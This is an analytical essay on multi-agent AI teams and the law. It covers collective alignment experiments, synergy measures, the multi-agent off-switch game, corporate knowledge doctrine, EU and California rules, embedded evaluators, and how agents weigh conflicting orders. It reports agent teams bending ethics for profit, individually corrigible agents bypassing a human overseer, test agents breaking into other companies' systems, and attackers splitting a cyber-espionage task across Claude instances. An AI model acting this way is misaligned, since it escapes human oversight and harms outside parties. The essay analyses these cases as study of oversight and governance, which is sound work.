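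Changing the structure of the consultancy made little difference. The researchers tried 90 versions with between 3 and 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and the number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which agents speak can greatly affect the outcome. These findings may be compatible, since agents who email one another over many rounds have no fixed order, while agents who speak in turn are constrained by what earlier agents said.

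Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. They claim only that some realistic teams behave worse than their members, and they state in their summary of the work, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, that not all teams do. This result is enough to show that models that each follow a specification won't always follow it as a team. It isn't evidence that the teams acquired a goal of their own, because the client's request supplied the profit motive from the start.

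### A collection or a whole

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a test of whether a group is just a collection of agents or an integrated whole. In the main experiment, ten instances of GPT-4.1 play a game in which each names a whole number and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to one another, don't know how many others are playing, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

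Agents that all react in the same way may never hit a shared target. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 47, and each agent guesses 5, for a total of 50. If they all go down by one, the total is 40, and if they all go back up, it is 50 again. They would reach 47 if three went down by one and seven stayed at 5. The agents therefore need to behave differently from one another without being able to agree who does what.

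Riedl looks for synergy, meaning information about the group's future that the group as a whole provides and no single member does. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. If *V* is the group's error in this round, *V*′ its error in the next, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the members' current guesses (measured from an equal share of the target), the score is

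*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)].

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the members do when their separate predictions are added up.

For example, suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's state is whether their guesses match. If that state always carries over to the next round, knowing it gives one bit of information about the future, while knowing one agent's guess gives none, so the formula gives a score of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both agents instead always make the same guess, and that guess determines what happens next, knowing either agent's guess gives the full bit, and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

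A perfectly synchronised group gets a negative synergy score, even though a model that treats it as one agent would predict its behaviour very well. Synergy is therefore better evidence of a division of labour than of unity, and a low score is no reason to stop treating a group as one agent.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version gave only the rules. The persona version also gave each agent a name, an occupation, a personality and values. One agent, for example, justified its guess by its experience with cattle. The third version kept the personas and also told each agent to think about what the other agents might do.

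Groups showed synergy on average under all three prompts, although they stayed fairly chaotic with plain instructions. Personas gave the agents more stable differences, but the guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only when the agents were told to think about others. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group. Larger models from other developers gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate and Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly.

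Yet the groups found the target about equally often under all three sets of instructions. Neither more synergy nor more redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups with plenty of both did better. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the main synergy test at the usual 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so a company couldn't use the test in this form to find out whether a particular team is integrated.

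As Riedl stresses, a positive result also doesn't show that a group thinks or is conscious, since very simple systems can have synergy. Nor does it show that the group outperforms a single agent, which could easily find the number by halving the range after each guess. The result comes from one game in which every agent already had the goal of hitting the target, so it can't show that a group has formed a goal its members lack.

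### Services and group-level goals

Perhaps nobody should expect a team of AI models to have a single goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of picturing very advanced AI as a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He recommended looking instead at what AI systems do, which is perform tasks to provide services. One service might translate, another design circuits and another test the designs. Together, such services could be as capable as a superintelligent agent. They could supply an agent as one of their products, but wouldn't need one to drive progress.

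A consultancy staffed by narrow AI specialists looks a lot like Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services without goals. One objection to this picture is that someone who wants an AI to earn money with hardly any supervision is asking for an agent, and developers will sell them one. The more important objection here is that the services might behave like an agent once somebody connects them.

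*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) develops this second objection with Dennett's approach. Assuming that a combination of narrow tools has goals may work well for predicting what it does, even if the same assumption may not help with any single tool. The paper's example is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures with nobody in charge. The actor-critic system is an even clearer case, because it pursues reward although neither of its parts is scored on reward.

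Combining systems can also remove limits that made each of them safe. An AI model that forgets everything after each task can't carry out a plan lasting months, but it can do so together with another system that keeps notes and gives them back before each new task. Interaction may change behaviour even when systems don't divide the work. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that conformity can keep a population of individually well-behaved agents in a bad state. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that such effects depend on the number of agents in unexpected ways.

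In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following year are a plausible example. Drexler may still be right that a service need not have goals, but a system made up of services could have them, and testing each service separately can't settle whether it does.

### When each agent would wait for permission

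An AI agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it or switch it off. Whether a team of corrigible agents is also corrigible depends on what the agents expect of one another.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed why a single agent might not want to disable its off switch. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. Suppose it wants what the human wants, and thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a human who knows the action's true value will allow it only if it is good.

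Waiting is less attractive if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out how much less when the agent's beliefs about the value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If *β* measures how erratic the human is, the agent is willing to wait when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

When *σ* and *β* both equal 1, the agent will ask before acting only if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. If *μ* is higher, the agent is sure enough of doing good that it will act without asking.

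They then gave two agents one human overseer. In their example, each agent controls an advertising campaign and can launch it without the marketing manager's approval. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If the other agent is switched off, each slightly prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. The table shows what the first and second agents expect when both are running.

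| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the first agent waits while the second launches, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent can prevent this by launching too. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to launch. The manager loses control of two agents that would each have asked permission, and both agents expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

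Corrigibility does compose when the values of the agents' actions add up. The second agent then contributes the same value whether the first acts, waits or switches off, so its contribution doesn't affect the first agent's decision. Agrawal and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of agents. They call it a knife-edge case because small departures from additivity can break it. Suppose that two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the other agent acts, an agent with a *μ* of 0.4 values its own contribution at 0.55, which is over the threshold of 0.5, so it acts too. An agent with a *μ* of 0.2 would still wait, so a small departure matters only for agents that were already close to acting.

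The result depends on strong assumptions. There are two agents and one human manager, the agents choose at the same time without communicating, and their beliefs are fixed and known to each other. The manager must also be fallible, because neither agent could gain by launching first if both thought the manager always picked the best option. The agents must also be able to bypass the manager, so a company could avoid the problem by making it impossible to launch without approval.

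Letting the agents talk would help in some cases. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting together and acting together are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, so a credible message might be enough to keep both systems waiting. In the advertising example, a promise wouldn't be enough, because the first agent does better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39) even when it is sure the second will wait.

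These mathematical results show that testing each agent's willingness to be switched off separately can miss the problem completely. They don't establish how often real AI agents would behave this way.

### One agent with many hands

Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that holds the objective, assigns the work and combines the results. There is a good case for treating such a team as a single agent. The other agents may exist for only a few minutes, see only what the orchestrator sends them, and have no aims beyond their assigned task. Developers also train AI models to follow an orchestrator's orders. Krasner's argument about presidents is stronger here, because an orchestrator writes its subordinates' instructions and those subordinates have no careers or voters of their own.

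The consultancy experiment partly supports this view. A forecaster who treated the team as one agent trying to please the client would have predicted the loan proposal fairly well, while one who relied on how Opus 4.1 behaves by itself would have predicted a refusal.

A cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits the unitary model even better. As Anderson describes it, a hacking group had Claude break an attack into harmless-looking tasks, which other instances of Claude then carried out. The whole operation served the hackers' goal, but anyone who examined the instances separately would have found mostly innocent work. Treating a team as one agent is therefore, if anything, a reason to test the team as a unit, with its orchestrator and its real instructions, and not only its individual members.

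Whether to treat the team as one agent or several matters more for deciding what to repair. If the team is one agent, changing the orchestrator's goals should be enough, but if it is several, the constraint can still get lost as the orchestrator passes instructions to the other models, even if its goals are good. A developer can test which view is more accurate by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the team acts as one agent | If it acts as several |
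|---|---|---|
| Give the orchestrator a new objective | All the work shifts to serve it | Some of the work still serves the old one |
| Move a decisive fact from one agent to another | The decision stays the same | The decision depends on who has the fact |
| Have one agent raise a serious objection | The objection counts the same whoever raises it | Its effect depends on who raises it and who is listening |
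| Make a harmful shortcut unprofitable | The team stops using it | The team may go on using it |

The last row would help explain why the news program promoted false stories. False stories attracted more readers in that task, so code that promoted them by mistake would look just like code written to win readers. The researchers could change the task so that true stories attracted more readers. If the team still put false stories first, the cause would be a mix-up between two coders. If the team switched to true stories, it would be behaving like an agent that wanted readers.

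Moving a fact between agents is like moving income between a husband and wife, and some evidence suggests that it would matter. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave teams a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clues spread among the members. When three agents had two clues each, the team was right 26% of the time. With four clues each it was right 96% of the time, and with four agents covering all 16 clues it was always right. The AI model was the same throughout, but the more successful teams also saw more clues in total, so the results show the value of complete information more clearly than the effect of who holds it. A cleaner test would keep the clues the same and shuffle them among the agents. Han also found that better organisation adds little when a more capable AI model can do the same job directly.

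One further comparison is with a single agent that has the team's whole budget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring

Γ = (team's performance) / (single agent's performance with the same resources).

If a team scores 60 and a single agent using the same amount of computing scores 50, Γ is 1.2, and working together has improved the score. If Γ is 1 or less, the team has no advantage beyond its larger computing budget. Γ doesn't show whether the team is one agent or several, since either could be efficient. But the same comparison would be useful for safety, because a single agent with enough time to search might also find the profitable but harmful loan scheme. In that case, splitting up the team wouldn't make the bank's customers any safer.

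## Rules and instructions addressed to "the developer"

If a bank's lending scheme harms its customers, a court can order the bank to compensate them without finding out whether the scheme came from one AI agent, a team of agents or a committee of managers. The court needs a legal person that owed the customers a duty, has money, and will still exist when the case ends. That person needn't have a single set of goals, so a rule can often hold an organisation responsible as one person even where a model that treats it as one agent would fail to predict its behaviour.

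Deterring a developer also requires some prediction of how it will respond. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion has a 10% chance of being fined 3% of its sales if it skips a safety test. The fine would be $600 million, so skipping the test has an expected cost of $60 million. Running the test would delay a launch and cost $20 million, so a company that acted as one profit-seeking agent would run it. But suppose the launch manager gets a $100,000 bonus for launching on time, and would have a 10% chance of losing a job worth $300,000 to them if the company were caught. The manager's expected loss from skipping the test is only $30,000, which is less than the bonus, so the manager skips it. The fine falls on the right body, but it won't deter the manager unless the company makes its managers bear some of the cost.

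### Who counts as the developer

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company therefore can't avoid the duties by hiring someone else to do the training.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also write technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from these last two duties unless they are among the most capable. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The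 Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Several companies may work on the same AI model, so the law must also define when one of them takes over responsibility. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that uses 10²⁴ operations to modify it remains a customer, while one that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider.

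California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The strictest duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose yearly revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeds $500 million. A developer that earns $300 million and has an affiliate that earns $250 million is therefore large, even if the two companies have separate managers who never communicate.

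None of these definitions depends on whether the company's leaders agree with one another. But SB 53 does give a large developer a reason to keep its judgments consistent over time, which List and Pettit thought a group must do to count as an agent. The developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and if it changes the framework substantially, it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A new chief executive can still reverse the company's policy, but must do so publicly.

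### Where the law reaches inside

Rules addressed to a company as a whole don't specify who in it has to do the work. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for signatories to decide who oversees large-scale risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that the risk-management system functions. A company might give these jobs to a board committee, a head of research, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. They may still disagree, but someone is responsible for a worrying test result, so a release is less likely to go ahead because nobody had the job of stopping it.

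Whistleblower law covers cases in which someone inside a company knows about a danger that the company would prefer to keep quiet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists extended whistleblower protections among the law's main provisions. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

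"Covered" employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester is covered, but a salesperson who learns that someone suppressed the tester's report may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act, is broader and also protects contractors and former staff.

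These protections treat a company as several actors with different information and interests, although the same statutes impose their duties on the company as one legal person. The two treatments are compatible because the state can fine the company as a whole and still learn of violations from many people within it.

### What a company knows

Some laws punish a company only if it knew what it was doing, so courts must decide what it means for a company to know something. American courts have traditionally held that a company knows what its employees learn in the course of their work. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision and points out that managers could keep the company innocent by dividing the work so that no employee ever knew enough to be guilty.

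Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company may know what no single employee knows. The First Circuit accepted this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank failed to file the reports. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew all three. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

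The doctrine treats a company as having pooled its employees' information when it had failed to do so. That makes it plainly false as a prediction. It makes more sense as a rule, because a company that is responsible for everything its employees know has a reason to let its tellers and lawyers talk to each other.

Courts have limited the practice of adding up what a company's employees know and attributing it to the company. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that this approach appears only sporadically in the case law. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc* (1990), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania said that employees' knowledge can be added up but their specific intent can't. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove fraud against a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation,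 by adding up scattered facts that its employees knew.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, raises the more general problem that a company that failed to connect its employees' facts may only have been careless, and the law normally treats carelessness as less serious than knowledge. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, he also criticises the law for using one doctrine for all corporations, regardless of size or industry. Size matters because adding together what employees know makes a developer with 10,000 employees "know" far more than one with 50, however well it is run. This approach could also discourage testing, since every test result would add to what the company is treated as having known.

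In the earlier example, three teams each found one warning sign of a disastrous flaw, and the three signs together would have shown that the flaw was more likely than not. If a court adds up what the teams knew, the company knew about all three signs, but it didn't obviously know the conclusion, which nobody had drawn. To punish the release, the court would have to say that the company should have drawn that conclusion, which is an accusation of negligence.

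It is also unclear how the doctrine, which was made for employees, applies to AI agents. Whether a company knows what is in the context of one of its 10,000 running instances is an open question. If it doesn't, a developer could recreate the old gap by giving the compartmentalised work to instances.

### The European investigations

In summer 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents may become the first large test of the AI Act's duties. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into both companies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information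 and was assessing the replies. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

A provider has a duty to assess and reduce risks whatever its staff intended, so the fact that nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face is not necessarily a defence. The Commission wouldn't have to show that OpenAI acted as one agent. Evidence that one team had seen the agents' message board while another rebuilt the system without understanding it would, if anything, count against the company.

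The companies have a better argument about scope. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before an AI model goes on the market (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*), and most of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of an unreleased research model. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such failures. The outcome may therefore depend on whether scope is determined by the AI model, which wasn't for sale, or by the provider, which was already selling other models.

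### Four companies as one

The law can also make the opposite mistake of treating several organisations as if they had made one decision. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, as did Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of a subscription, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. By early December the press had reported no ruling.

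*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

American antitrust law makes nearly the same distinctions as this subject requires. Companies may behave alike because they see the same thing, or because they watch their rivals and adjust, but neither is enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, beyond parallel behaviour and an assertion that the companies conspired.

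Both sides have some evidence. A public proposal that three rivals publicly accepted within hours looks more like an agreement than four companies reacting separately to the same events. If slowing down alone loses customers, a company that does it may well be relying on a promise from the others. But all four had just watched AI agents escape from tests, which could have alarmed them separately, and public support for a slowdown doesn't show that any of them had slowed down. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, which suggests that he thought some of the necessary agreements had not yet been made. Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption is more useful to the plaintiffs.

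The companies' next actions would be better evidence of an agreement than their leaders' posts. If each company slows after an incident of its own and none reacts when another speeds up, the agreement probably doesn't exist. The suit also assumes that a chief executive's post commits the company, but people within a company may disagree, as OpenAI employees did when they signed letters opposing their management's plans.

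### Inspectors inside the companies

A developer's published reports leave out most of what outsiders would like to know about its decisions, such as who received a test result and when. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like an employee's. Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

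This is a considerable change from earlier practice. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator in that position learns only what the company thinks to hand over, while someone with an employee's access can read what colleagues wrote to one another before the official answer existed and find out whether the people who signed a report agreed with it.

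The first results also show the limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to read it. A company statement normally gives a single position, without showing this kind of uncertainty among the people behind it.

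SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and an office in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it grants METR. Amodei had compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

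The criticism is a strong objection to the idea that METR can stop Anthropic from doing something, but a weaker one to the idea that METR can inform people who might. Six people among more than 5,000 employees will miss a lot, but only one of them has to read the right thread to find something worth reporting. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an awkward finding, outsiders would learn something from that too.

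OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor whose scope covers only one department will find it hard to trace a warning that got lost between that department and another.

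### Who speaks for the company to an AI model

Developers also write rules for their AI models, and these rules must specify whose orders count as the developer's. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 ranks Anthropic above the businesses and people who use Claude, but it doesn't equate Anthropic with its staff. It says Claude should doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. When people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle the matter. The constitution justifies this by the company's legal responsibility for Claude, not by any special wisdom on its part.

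Claude's constitution says that if Claude has strong evidence that its weights have been stolen, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes involve extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, because such seizures used to need the cooperation of many people.

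The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on where an instruction comes from. Its highest rules come only from the document itself, and no message can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from businesses that build on the model, and then those from users. An OpenAI executive who types an order into an ordinary chat therefore has only a user's authority. The Spec also forbids the model to treat OpenAI's benefit as a goal in itself. These rules guard well against an executive who pretends to speak for the company in a conversation, but less well against one who can change the system message or the training.

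Both documents discourage the AI model from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. This is sensible while AI models can't easily tell a crime from a test or a trick. But SB 53 protects a safety tester who reports to the attorney general, and if an AI agent takes over the tester's job, the company has one fewer person who might make such a report.

### Two executives, two orders

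Suppose an AI agent operates a developer's release system. The head of product tells it to make a new AI model available for download at midnight. An hour later, the head of safety tells it to wait until a worrying test has been repeated. The agent can't resolve the conflict by asking what "the developer" wants, because the two heads disagree about that.

Under the Model Spec, a later instruction by default replaces an earlier one at the same level. The agent would therefore wait, but it would release if the messages had arrived in the other order. The rule works well when one person changes their mind, but when two people disagree, it lets whoever writes last decide. The Spec also lets the AI model question an instruction that looks like a mistake, so a sensible agent would ask before midnight.

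Claude's constitution allows for different people to have authority over different matters, as in any large organisation, and it favours the more cautious instruction when a business's instructions conflict. The agent should therefore check how the company makes release decisions. If the release policy requires the head of safety's signature, there is no conflict, because the head of product's order is incomplete without it. If the head of safety only advises, the agent should make sure the head of product has seen the objection, and then release.

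If there is no written policy, the agent has to weigh the risk of delaying an authorised release against the risk of making an unauthorised one. Suppose a night's delay costs $100,000 and an unauthorised release costs $20 million. Waiting is better if the chance that the release is unauthorised is above 100,000/20,000,000, or 0.5%, which it nearly always will be when a senior executive has just objected. The drawback is that any executive can then hold up any release by sending the agent a message, even though the company never decided to give executives that power.

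Waiting isn't always the cautious choice, though. If the head of safety wanted to shut down a deployment that was attacking another company and the head of product wanted to keep it running, an agent that did nothing until they agreed would in effect be siding with the head of product.

Suppose the head of product writes to an AI agent that the chief executive has approved a release. Claude's constitution says that if another AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against other information. The same precaution makes sense when a person relays the approval. Murati testified that Altman once told her, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review. The agent should ask the chief executive or look for the approval in the company's records.

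Now suppose that at ten an engineer who works for the head of product starts retraining the agent, without permission, to ignore the safety team. If the agent has strong evidence of this, then under the constitution it should stop work and say so, but not lock the engineer out. Stopping may not prevent the release, because someone may be able to publish the AI model by hand before midnight. The agent could also be wrong about who is breaking the rules, since it knows only what is in its context, and the head of safety may have forged an objection. Even then, stopping is the safer error, because the company can still release the AI model in the morning but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.
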